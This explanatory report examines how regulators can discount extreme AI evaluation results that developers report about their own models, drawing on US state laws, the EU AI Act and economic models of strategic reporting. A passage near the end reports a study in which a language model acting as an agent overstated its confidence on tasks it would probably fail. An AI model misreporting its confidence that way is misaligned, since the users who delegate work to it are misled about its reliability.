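# Discounting extreme AI evaluation results that developers report about their own models

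## What developers report, who receives it, and what makes a figure extreme

Companies that build the most capable AI models also test them and report the results to regulators, government institutes and the public. A self-reported result is an evaluation figure that the developer produced and submitted and that nobody else has measured again. Some of these figures are extreme. For example, a new model may solve nearly every problem in a test that its predecessor failed, or a safeguard may stop every attack the company tried on it. People who have to act on such a figure must first decide how much of it to believe, and they know less about the test than the company does.

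Suppose a developer about to release a model reports that it refused all 1,000 test requests for help with making a biological weapon. The developer's previous model complied with 40 of the same requests. An official reading the report could accept the figure and raise no objection to the release. She could discount it, assume that perhaps one request in a hundred from real attackers would succeed, and press for a second layer of protection. Or she could ask someone independent to repeat the test, which takes time and needs the developer's cooperation. The figure would be the same whether the safeguards were excellent, the requests were easy to recognize as dangerous, or the test team fixed each failure it found and then reran the same requests.

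Economists call the party that knows and reports a result the sender, and the party that must act on the report the receiver. In AI evaluations, the developer is the sender and the overseer is the receiver. The overseer may be a regulator, a state office or a government testing institute.

### What the developer gains from each kind of figure

A capability score measures how well a model does tasks that are useful to customers, for example by the share of programming problems it solves. A high score helps the developer sell the model.

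A developer usually benefits from a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation. These evaluations measure what a model could do for someone with bad intentions, or what harm it could do with nobody directing it, and a high score triggers duties. California's SB 53, for instance, requires a large developer to publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, describe the protections it applies based on those assessments, and follow its own document. A score just over a threshold can mean extra security work or a later release.

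A safeguard figure measures how well protections work, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses or the number of hours hired attackers needed to get past a filter. Here the developer gains from a good result, whether a high or a low number is better.

The same test can belong to more than one of these kinds. Skill at troubleshooting a virology experiment is useful both to a vaccine laboratory and to someone trying to make a pathogen, so the same score may appear in marketing and count towards a danger threshold. The developer then has an incentive to report a high score for marketing and a low one to stay below the threshold.

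An honest developer can also arrive at a conveniently low danger score more easily than a conveniently high capability score. Elicitation is the prompts, tools, attempts and tuning that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do in a test. Weak elicitation produces a low score even when the developer reports everything accurately. A low danger score therefore calls for questions about how much effort went into elicitation, even when the overseer has no reason to suspect dishonesty.

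Reporting a high danger figure can harm or benefit a developer, depending on the audience. People tend to place more trust in a report against interest, meaning one that harms the sender if the receiver believes it, and they are often right to. But a danger claim can also serve as advertising. A developer that announces that its model finds unknown flaws in widely used software admits to a hazard, but it also describes a product that security teams would pay for. The figure's credibility therefore depends on the developer's net gain from being believed. Several laws require developers to send some risk assessments to a state office in confidence. An alarming result that appears only in such a filing has little value as publicity, which is a reason to give it more weight than the same result in a launch announcement.

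### Extreme figures, discounts and the two errors

A figure is extreme if it is far from what the receiver expected, or if it is at the end of its scale, such as 99% solved or zero failures. The first sense depends on the reader. A score of 90% may surprise an official whose last information is a year old but not one who follows the field every month. The second sense is the same for every reader, and it limits the direction of error, since a score of 100% can be too high but not too low.

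The discount is the gap between the reported figure and the receiver's best estimate after reading the report. Suppose an overseer expected a new model to solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer reports 90%. After reading the report, including what it discloses about the test, she estimates 70%. Her discount is 90 − 70 = 20 percentage points.

Whether 20 points was too much depends on the estimate that her evidence, properly weighed, supported at the time. If it supported 80%, the right discount was 10 points and she over-discounted by 10. If it supported only 60%, the right discount was 30 points and she under-discounted by 10. A later measurement might put the true value at 90%, but a discount of 10 points could still have been sensible, just as a 30% forecast of rain can be sound even if it rains.

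When a developer reports a figure below what an overseer expected, the discount moves her estimate above the reported figure. Suppose the same overseer expected a model to score 50% on a test of dangerous skills, read a report of 10% and settled on 30%. She applied a discount of 20 points by believing the model more capable than the developer claimed. Near the end of a scale, percentage points give a poor sense of a discount's size. If a developer reports that a safeguard works 99.9% of the time and the overseer estimates 99%, the discount is only 0.9 points, but her estimate implies 10,000 failures per million harmful requests instead of 1,000.

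An error in the overseer's estimate does damage mainly when it moves the estimate across a threshold at which she would act differently. If the rules for the hacking tasks require stronger security above 75%, the reported 90% and the warranted estimate of 80% are both over the threshold. The overseer's estimate of 70% is under it, so she ignores a warning she should heed. If the threshold were 65%, the same error would not change what she does.

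Over-discounting a safeguard figure has another cost. The overseer restricts or delays a model whose protections were in fact adequate, and the people who would have used it go without. Under-discounting leads towards unsafe release, because she takes an inflated safeguard figure, or a danger score that came out low for want of effort, as grounds for letting the model out. (Under-discounting can also produce needless restriction, where a developer has exaggerated a danger for publicity.)

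Disbelieving a figure is therefore different from being cautious. An overseer who mainly fears an unsafe release should closely scrutinise excellent safeguard figures and low danger scores, but be slow to dismiss a high danger score. If she were sceptical of everything a company claims, she would also discount the high danger scores, which would be reckless.

### Reporting duties and the price of a false statement

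Three American states have enacted very similar laws for frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. All three address catastrophic risk, meaning roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

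Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The report must summarize the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

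The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of this but makes the recipient a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may also write rules that require further reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Illinois, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signature, requires the summaries in machine-readable form to make claims about models easier to verify, and adds a yearly independent audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that these laws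 cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in one of the three states.

In the European Union, the AI Act binds providers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to show that they comply. Before putting a model on the market, signatories give a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for these models. The report describes how the provider identifies, analyses and mitigates systemic risks, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties start in August 2025 and the Commission begins enforcement a year later. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines on providers that intentionally or negligently supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, among other breaches.

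The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work with developers through voluntary agreements. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) notes that several developers share more details of their evaluations with such national institutes than they publish.

| Regime | Status | What the developer submits, and to whom | What a false or misleading statement can cost |
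|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026; Code voluntary | Code signatories: Model Report to the AI Office before the model goes on the market | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Public report at release; summary of internal-use risks to the Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months | Up to $1 million per violation |
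| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Public report at release; summary of internal-use risks to the new office, by default every three months | Up to $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Public report at release; summary of internal-use risks to the state's emergency management agency, by default every three months | Up to $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
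| Agreements with the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Voluntary | Evaluation details and model access, as each agreement provides | No dedicated fine; loss of trust, and whatever general law on false statements provides |

The maximum fines differ widely. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, while California's maximum of $1 million is about what the company takes in every 26 minutes. Earlier drafts of the state laws set higher maximums. SB 53's was $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and the RAISE Act's were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A fine is only one part of what economists call a lying cost, which also includes lost reputation and the discomfort of deceiving people.

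The state prohibitions also cover only statements that are *materially* false or misleading, and they exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that tested half-heartedly, got a low danger score and reported it sincerely would probably have a defence, at least if its methods were no worse than other companies'. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers all frontier developers, but the clauses on fines mention only large ones.

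The states do not prescribe the tests either. Each developer sets its own thresholds, runs the assessments under its own framework and summarises the results. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it describes the kind of material removed and keeps the full version for five years. The public report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so officials may first see an extreme figure on the day the model is released. None of the three laws requires their approval before release.

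### What model reports contain and what they omit

A developer can meet the state publication requirement by including the summaries in a larger document. Most will presumably use the model report (also called a system card or model card) that large developers already issue with a new model. This report typically names the tests, gives the scores, and includes some explanation of how the company ran the tests and what it concludes about risk.

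*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues, proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability that is meant to show how much an outsider can do with that account. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison, and interpretation. Reed and colleagues then applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately before all three authors settled the differences, and the companies had a chance to object.

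Of the 23 criteria the authors counted, 16 were at least partly satisfied somewhere in the three reports, eight of them fully. Far fewer were satisfied for individual tests. The o3 report met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biological-risk questions. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. These reports are old, and the authors have the impression that reporting has grown more detailed over time. But they chose three of the most detailed reports available, and some companies had published nothing comparable for their flagship models.

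Omitting results from a harder version of a test can hide an extreme result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models help with problems in laboratory work. It used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's results showed no progress between the models, possibly because the easier version could no longer distinguish between strong models.

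The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. The same scores can be described as "somewhat better than the last model" or "as good as a specialist or better", and an overseer would react very differently to each description.

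Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. None gave a sample question from its tests. This matters most for private tests, such as Anthropic's 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, because readers cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan. None described elicitation in full, so an outsider could not tell whether a low score meant that the model lacked a skill or that the test failed to bring it out. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may be withholding this material to avoid helping attackers or rivals, and that they could show it to an independent party instead. The reports also did not state concrete conditions that would falsify their conclusions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but no company specified what combination of results would have led it to a higher risk rating.

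## Estimating how far a developer would shade the figure

A developer that gains from a high figure has a reason to inflate it, and an overseer who knows this can correct for some of the inflation. To decide how much, she has to judge whether the developer gains from a higher or lower figure and how much it would lose by misstating it. She can estimate both roughly without seeing the test. If a false capability claim has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, for instance, California's maximum fine amounts to an expected loss of only $100,000, so most of the deterrent must come from lost reputation and from employees who refuse to put their names to a false figure.

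Economists have modeled what happens when a sender and a receiver both understand these incentives and reason well about each other. People don't behave exactly as the models assume, but an overseer can use them to get a starting estimate.

### Inflation that the reader can subtract

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender who knows a true value on a bounded scale and claims some value on the same scale. The sender wants the receiver to think the value is higher than it is. But lying also makes the sender worse off, and the loss grows ever more steeply as the claim moves away from the truth.

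Almost every sender in this model inflates its figure, but the receiver is not systematically fooled, because she expects the inflation and works back from the claim to the truth. A sender that told the truth would do badly, because she would mark its figure down as well. Senders therefore keep inflating, even though lying is penalized and deceives nobody over most of the scale.

Kartik solves one version completely. All true values are equally likely, and the sender's losses grow with the square of two distances: how far the receiver's estimate falls from the one the sender wants, and how far the claim departs from the truth. Put this on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a developer wants the overseer to overrate its model by 12 points, and the second loss has 0.8 times the weight of the first. The overseer can then recover the truth from the report:

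true value = report − 15 × (1 − exp(−report/15))

Over most of the scale she subtracts 15 points, which is 12 divided by 0.8. She takes a report of 75 to mean a true value of about 60, and a report of 30 to mean about 17. If the developer's penalty for lying were twice as large, she would subtract 7.5 points.

### Pooling at the top of the scale

Subtracting the estimated exaggeration from a reported figure doesn't work near 100. A developer whose true value is 90 would have to report 105 to set itself apart from one at 89, but the scale stops at 100. Kartik shows that some of the highest senders (here, developers) must therefore all send the top message, however large the penalty for lying, as long as telling the truth carries the smallest penalty for every sender.

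With the numbers above, pooling starts at a true value of 80. A developer at exactly 80 is indifferent between reporting 95, which the overseer will read as 80, and telling a bigger lie by reporting 100, which she will read as a higher value. Every developer above 80 reports 100. Since true values are uniformly distributed, the average in that group is 90, so that is the overseer's best estimate after a report of 100.

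She takes 10 points off the perfect score, less than the 15 she takes off a report of 95, but she is less certain of the true value. After a report of 95 she knows that it is 80, while after a report of 100 she knows only that it is between 80 and 100. If her rules depend on whether the true value exceeds 95, there is a one in four chance that it does, and thinking harder about the report won't improve that estimate. A perfect score is a good reason to ask for another measurement, preferably on a harder test that leaves room for higher scores, such as SecureBio used for o3 and o1, but not to take off another 15 points out of general suspicion.

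More developers pool on the same figure when the penalty for lying is small relative to how far they want to be overrated. If they want to be overrated by 50 points and the weight on lying is 0.25 or less, they all report 100, and the overseer's estimate stays at its starting value of 50.

### A scale without a ceiling

Some measures have no maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete or the hours that attackers need to get past a filter. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) analyses reports on such a scale and gives the sender two costs. The lying cost, with weight c, penalises a report that departs from what the accepted reporting language prescribes. The deception cost, with weight e, penalises the sender for leaving the receiver with a belief that differs from the sender's own.

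A developer's wish to report the literal truth can conflict with its wish not to mislead the reader, because a score can be correct under the official procedure and still give the wrong impression. Suppose that some benchmark questions leaked into a model's training data, and the developer knows that the official scoring procedure now overstates the model's ability. The official score would be literally true but misleading, while a lower figure that allows for the leak would depart from the procedure but inform the reader better.

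In the model, θ is the true state, measured so that zero is what the receiver expected. The sender sees a signal s, which is θ plus some measurement error, and also sees the language noise x. The literally truthful report is s + x. The sender chooses its report r to maximise

P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E[θ|s])²

Here P(r) is the receiver's estimate after reading r, and E[θ|s] is the sender's own estimate given its signal. The first term is the gain from being believed, and the other two are the costs of lying and deception. With normal distributions for θ, the error and x, Bertomeu and Cheynel find an equilibrium in which the receiver's estimate is a straight line in the report. Its slope b, the distance she moves her estimate for each extra unit reported, is the positive solution of

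e·b² − b(eλ − cΔ) − c = 0

The symbol λ is the share of the variance in the sender's signal that comes from the true state, so a test without error has λ = 1. Δ is the variance of the literally truthful report divided by the variance of the state, and it grows with both measurement error and language noise. If m is the mean of the language noise, average inflation is b/c + m, and the receiver's estimate is

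P(r) = b × (r − b/c − m)

She subtracts the inflation she expects and multiplies what remains by b.

Suppose the state variance is 1, λ = 0.8, Δ = 2 and m = 0, so one unit is one standard deviation of the overseer's uncertainty before she reads the report. With c = 1 and e = 0, the equation reduces to 2b = 1, which gives a slope of 0.5. Average inflation is also 0.5. Her estimate from a report r is 0.5r − 0.25, so a report of 3 leads her to estimate 1.25. If she expected a model to manage one-hour tasks and each unit is a doubling of task length, the developer has reported eight hours and she estimates about 2.4 hours.

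Most of that discount accounts for noise rather than lying. If she knew that the developer always reported the literal figure, she would still read 3 as 1.5. Her suspicion of inflation lowers the estimate by only another 0.25.

If the developer also cares about misleading her, with e = 1, the equation becomes b² + 1.2b − 1 = 0. The slope is then about 0.566, and she reads the same report as about 1.38. The table adds two cases with a lower lying cost.

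| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Average inflation | Estimate after report r | Reading of a report of 3 | Variance left after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50r − 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.50r − 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57r − 0.32 | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2.69 | 0.67r − 1.81 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The last column shows how much of the initial variance of 1 remains. The remainder cannot go below 0.20, the developer's own uncertainty about the state.

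### Why more inflation can come with more information

In the last two rows, cutting the lying cost c from 1 to 0.25 makes inflation almost five times as large but also makes the report more informative. A high lying cost keeps the report close to the literal figure, including the noise in the language. When the lying cost is lower, the developer can leave out more of that noise, and it wants to because it also loses when the overseer is misled. It passes on 76% of the noise when c is 1 and 36% when c is 0.25. The added inflation does no harm as long as the overseer knows its size.

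A developer whose signal is 2 and whose language noise happens to be zero has a best estimate of 1.6. With the higher lying cost, it reports 2.77 and the overseer estimates 1.25. With the lower one, it reports 4.93 and she estimates 1.51, which is closer to what the developer believes. If e is zero, however, the developer passes on all the noise whatever c is, and a lower lying cost only inflates the report.

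This is a weak argument for lenient penalties. As c approaches zero, inflation and the sender's costs both grow without limit, and Bertomeu and Cheynel note that a sender who could refuse to communicate probably would. The UK and US testing institutes would be exposed to such refusals because they rely on voluntary agreements. In an extension where the enforcer sees only the report and the literal figure, and never learns the true state, penalties for deception also do not improve communication. For such penalties to work in AI evaluations, someone would eventually have to find out what the model could do, through an independent test or an incident.

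Kartik reaches the opposite result, that higher lying costs make reports more informative. In his model the language is exact and information is lost only at the ceiling, so when senders inflate less, fewer of them reach it. Bertomeu and Cheynel's model has no ceiling, and information is lost because the language is flawed. Kartik's model is closer to a precisely defined pass rate near 100%, and theirs to an open-ended score with loose conventions.

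### Whether an extreme figure deserves extra doubt

On the open scale, the overseer's estimate rises at the same rate however high the report is. With c = 1 and e = 0, she reads a report of 3 as 1.25 and a report of 6 as 2.75, so each extra unit reported adds half a unit to her estimate. Her discount grows from 1.75 to 3.25 only because the correction for noise is proportional to the report, while the allowance for shading stays the same. She would discount too much if she credited half of each unit up to 3 and ignored everything above that.

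The straight line depends on assuming normal distributions and squared costs. If a broken grading script occasionally produces absurd scores, the slope should be flatter for the largest reported scores, to allow for errors rather than lying.

An overseer can reach the right slope even if she starts from the wrong one. Bertomeu and Cheynel let the sender (here, the developer) and the receiver (the overseer) adapt to each other repeatedly. With c and e both at 1, an overseer who begins by taking reports at face value goes through slopes of 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.59, while one who begins by ignoring them goes through 0, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.56. Both end at 0.566. But each round assumes that the two sides know the costs and the noise, and an overseer who sees only a few major releases a year has little chance to learn them from experience.

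Under a yes-or-no rule, an overseer has more reason to doubt a report slightly below the threshold than one far below it. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) describes a single sender whose only reason to lie is to change a receiver's choice between two actions. Suppose a model needs extra security if its danger score is above 50, all scores are equally likely, and a developer with a true score of 60 would find it just worthwhile to understate it by 20 points. In the least informative outcome of the paper's model, developers with true scores between 40 and 60 all report 40, and everyone else tells the truth. Those below 40 don't need to lie, and those above 60 would need too large a lie for it to be worthwhile. A report of 40 therefore leaves the overseer's estimate at 50, exactly on the threshold, while she can take a report of 10 at face value.

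A score modestly below the threshold is the suspicious figure here, but only if the developer gains nothing from an even lower one. A company that also advertises its model's safety would have a reason to shade the score further down.

An extreme claim can also be easier to expose as false. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) gives the example of Airbnb's "superhost" label, which requires hosts to cancel less than 1% of bookings. A guest whose booking is cancelled, and who hears of another recent cancellation by the same host, has good reason to doubt the label. The same can be true of safeguard figures. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests when the true rate is 95%. A hundred fresh, independent requests would produce five failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.6%. A test of that size could barely distinguish a claimed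 60% from a true 55%. This makes a near-perfect rate riskier to claim falsely than a mediocre one, but only if outsiders can run such a test on comparable requests.

### Low danger scores and reports against interest

When the developer gains from a low figure, the correction for shading changes sign. With c = 1 and e = 0, the overseer reads a danger score as 0.5r + 0.25. She reads a score 3 units below what she expected as 1.25 below, and a score 3 units above as 1.75 above. She would read a capability score 3 units above as only 1.25 above. The noise is the same for both kinds of score, but a developer shading its danger score would have pushed it down.

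This difference grows as lying gets easier. With c = 0.25, she reads a report of 3 as 0.5 if the developer gains from it and as 2.5 if the developer loses. She reads a reported danger score of 1 as 1.5, so she should think the model more dangerous than the developer reported, even though the report was already above her expectation. She should therefore not treat a developer's admission as the upper limit of the danger.

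A developer can probably shade a danger score more easily than a capability score. In all these models, a larger misstatement is worse for the sender, but a developer can lower a danger score without misstating anything, by making little effort to elicit dangerous capabilities. If the developer would gain equally from shading either score, an overseer should therefore allow for more shading in a low danger score than in a high capability score, unless the developer shows that it tested thoroughly.

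A high danger score still needs some discount. The discounted figure of 1.75 is well below the reported 3 because test errors affect candid developers too. If a grading script accepts wrong answers as working attack plans, a harmless model will look dangerous, and the developer may report the score in good faith.

### When the overseer cannot tell who gains

Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider a receiver who cannot see how much the sender gains from being believed. Her estimate is still linear in the report, but the slope is lower, because a high figure may now come from a strong model or from a developer unusually eager to be believed. With c = 1 and e = 0 again, and a gain that averages 1 with a variance of 1, the slope falls from 0.50 to 0.45, and she reads a report of 3 as 1.15 instead of 1.25.

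Hidden motives also change the effect of lying costs. When lying costs are low, raising them makes reports more informative because it reduces the variation that comes from motive. Beyond some point, language noise dominates, and raising them further makes reports less informative.

When a claim of danger also serves as publicity, the overseer can treat the developer's motive as hidden. Suppose a developer announces that its model finds serious software flaws at a rate 3 units above expectation. If the overseer cannot tell whether the developer gains or loses by being believed, she might set the average gain at zero and keep the variance at 1. She then makes no correction for average inflation, but the slope is still 0.45, so she estimates the true rate at 1.36 units above expectation. That is closer to the 1.25 she would give a self-serving report than to the 1.75 she would give a report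 against interest, because developers that profit from alarm push their figures up and are therefore overrepresented among those reporting very high ones.

She can learn more from what the developer does next. A report against the developer's own interest is more credible when the developer loses money by it, as it does if it delays the release or pays for the protections its claim implies. It loses very little if it announces a grave hazard and sells the model to everyone the following week. This evidence isn't conclusive, since restricted access can also be a selling point.

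A developer might also accept a small loss now to win trust for later. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study a two-round version of this problem with an AI agent that wants work. A user who does not know whether the agent is honest or able reads its stated confidence and decides whether to hire it. Reporting low confidence can lose the agent the current job, but it can also win the next one by persuading the user that the agent is honest. The agent strategically under-reports its confidence only if the user thinks that honest agents are a minority. The parallel with companies is loose, but it suggests some caution about an admission that does a developer little harm if the developer will soon file a report that matters much more to it.

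Arghal and colleagues also estimated how much of the damage a reader can undo by discounting. They had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculate that this way of reporting eliminated 68% of the gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71% came from information missing from the reports, which even a user who understood the agent's habits perfectly could not have recovered. An overseer faces the same limit when developers with different true results all report 100%.

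### Rival developers as a check

A second source with the opposite interest might expose shading by the first. Sanesi and Vaccari add a second sender of this kind to their model, and both senders observe the same facts. The second sender improves the receiver's decisions if it would lose enough by misreporting, because it then restrains the first sender without adding many distortions of its own. If it would lose little, the receiver may gain nothing. A sufficiently sceptical receiver can even do better with one sender than with two. Both senders tell the truth when the state is far from the receiver's threshold, so competition matters mainly when the state is near it.

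Rival AI developers don't fit this model well. They normally can't test a competitor's model before release or inspect its evaluation logs, so they don't observe the same facts, though they can rerun capability tests on the public version after release. Their interests are also mixed. A company may welcome restrictions on a competitor's model but still want regulators to accept low danger scores in general, since it will soon submit its own.

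### Believing a report without fully acting on it

Guo and Shmaya study a sender that is penalized for miscalibration, a gap between the probabilities it claims and what happens across many cases. The property site Redfin, for example, claims that homes it labels "hot" have at least a 70% chance of attracting an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya followed 2,150 of these homes and found that 53.1% attracted one in that time. They could check this without access to Redfin's algorithm because the site labels so many homes. An overseer has far fewer model releases to check, though each report contains many figures.

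In the main case, the sender wants to sell a product to a customer who wants to buy it only if it is good enough. When the penalty for miscalibration is small, the customer responds less to a favourable message. In the worked example, the message describes a product with a 60% chance of benefiting her and a 40% chance of harming her by the same amount. After this message, she buys 40% of the time when the weight on miscalibration is 0.5, and always buys when it is 1.25.

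In the equilibrium that is best for the sender, the message is accurate and the buyer believes it completely, so she applies no discount. She still buys only some of the time, which doesn't reflect disbelief but removes the sender's temptation to send the favourable message more often than the facts justify.

The sender also chooses messages that are further apart when the penalty for miscalibration is small. In the example, each extra use of the favourable message then adds 0.8 units of miscalibration, compared with 0.5 under the milder messages that a sender facing a larger penalty would choose. Extreme messages increase the penalty for cheating, which helps a sender with weak credibility to be believed. An extreme claim is therefore not in itself a sign of dishonesty.

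An overseer could apply this result by accepting an excellent safeguard figure as her best estimate, relaxing requirements for only some of the models reported with such a figure, and testing the others herself. But the result describes the equilibrium that is best for the sender, and the same game has other equilibria in which the sender's claims are inaccurate. The customer in the game is also indifferent between buying and not buying, so she loses nothing by hesitating, whereas holding back a well-protected model is a real loss.

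## Correcting for noise and selection when nobody has lied

In Bertomeu and Cheynel's worked example, noise alone justified halving the reported figure. The same kind of correction applies to any extreme figure from an honest developer, because test scores depend partly on luck, and good luck probably contributed to a score far above expectations. Statisticians correct for this by shrinkage, which means pulling a figure towards the prior expectation in proportion to its noise.

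### Shrinking a single honest score

Suppose an overseer expects a new model to score 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Her uncertainty is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, so she is about 95% sure that the true value lies between 30 and 70. The developer runs the test once and reports 90. The error in a single run is also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5.

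Any candidate for the true value, θ, becomes less plausible the further it is from the 50 she expected and the further it is from the 90 she read. With normal distributions, both penalties grow with the square of the distance, divided by the variance. Her best estimate is therefore the θ that minimises

(θ − 50)²/10² + (90 − θ)²/5²

The minimum is where (θ − 50)/100 = (90 − θ)/25, which gives θ = 82. For a prior mean m, prior variance τ², error variance σ² and report x, the general formula is

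estimate = m + (x − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The fraction is 100/125, or 0.8, so she credits 32 of the 40 points by which the report exceeded her expectation and discounts the other 8. Her estimate is still uncertain by about 4.5 points, and she should give the true value only about a 4% chance of being 90 or higher.

An error of 5 points is realistic for a small test. If a developer draws 36 questions at random from a large pool and the model can answer 90% of the pool, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of 5 points. Anthropic's private bioweapons set had 33 questions. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation would be just under 1 point, and the overseer would estimate 89.6.

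A higher score on a noisier test can lead to a lower estimate. If one developer reports 80 with an error of 5 and another reports 88 with an error of 15, the same overseer should estimate 74 for the first model and about 62 for the second. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* points to a paper by Denrell and Liu (2012) on this problem. When assessments differ enough in reliability, someone who picks the top scorer will predictably pick the wrong one.

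The correction is only as good as the prior, and it isn't obvious where the prior should come from. One reader raised this objection in the discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on this kind of adjustment. If the overseer expects 50 only because her information is old, someone better informed might expect 70 and, with the same spread, estimate 86, which would make the overseer's estimate of 82 too low by 4 points.

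### The best of several runs

Now suppose the developer ran the test ten times on the same model and reported the best score, 90. The highest of ten normal errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the expected excess is 1.54 × 5 = 7.7 points. But the best of ten also varies less than a single run, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 points instead of 5. The overseer should subtract the excess first, which gives 82.3, and then shrink that figure less than she would a single score:

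50 + 32.3 × 100/(100 + 2.9²) ≈ 79.7

(This treats the error of a maximum as normal. It is actually lopsided, and an exact calculation gives 79.3.)

If the developer had instead reported 90 as the average of its ten runs, the score would need almost no discount. The lecture notes *Large samples* (2009) give the shrunken estimate as (cm + nx̄)/(c + n), where x̄ is the average of n observations and the prior mean m counts as c further observations. Here c is 25/100, so the prior counts as a quarter of a run and the estimate is 89. The overseer should therefore rate the model about nine points higher if 90 was its average than if it was its best.

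Both calculations assume that the errors in different runs are independent. If all ten runs use the same questions and these happen to suit the model, every run's score is raised. Suppose that the error that varies from run to run has a standard deviation of 3 points and the error common to all runs has one of 4 points, which together make 5 because 3² + 4² = 5². The best of ten then has an expected excess of only 4.6 points, but rerunning the same questions doesn't remove the common error.

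Reporting the best of ten runs does little harm if the developer discloses it. The overseer can correct for it, and she ends up more certain than she would be after a single run. If the developer doesn't disclose it, she will treat the 90 as an ordinary score and estimate 82, about 2 points too high, which matters if her rules change at 80. The error is larger for less surprising figures. After a report of 60, she would estimate 58 instead of about 52.

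Undisclosed selection also makes comparisons between developers misleading. If two models both have a true value of 80, a developer that publishes a single run of the first will report 80 on average, while a developer that publishes the best of ten runs of the second will report 87.7 on average. An overseer who takes both figures at face value will think the second model is better.

She can get some evidence of selection from the figure itself. With the prior and error above, a report of 90 is about 5.5 times as probable if it is the best of ten runs as if it comes from a single run. If she first thought the two equally likely, she should now put the probability of selection at about 85%. This is a reason to ask the developer whether the score was selected, since other things can also produce a surprising score.

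A developer that publishes the lowest of ten danger scores creates the same error in the other direction. It may do so without meaning to mislead, if its staff think the higher scores were flukes.

### Choosing among variants

Developers more often choose between different versions of a model than between reruns of the same one. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the effect of picking the option with the highest estimated value. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option turns out worse on average than its estimate, because the choice favours options whose value was overestimated. With three equally good options, the expected shortfall is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the error, and with 30 it is about twice the standard deviation.

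Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, since the best option is then more likely to win on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three options at equal distances. If the true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54, and the best option wins 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, it falls to 0.21 and the best option wins 92% of the time. (Their original paper had put these disappointments much lower, at 0.22 and 0.05, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

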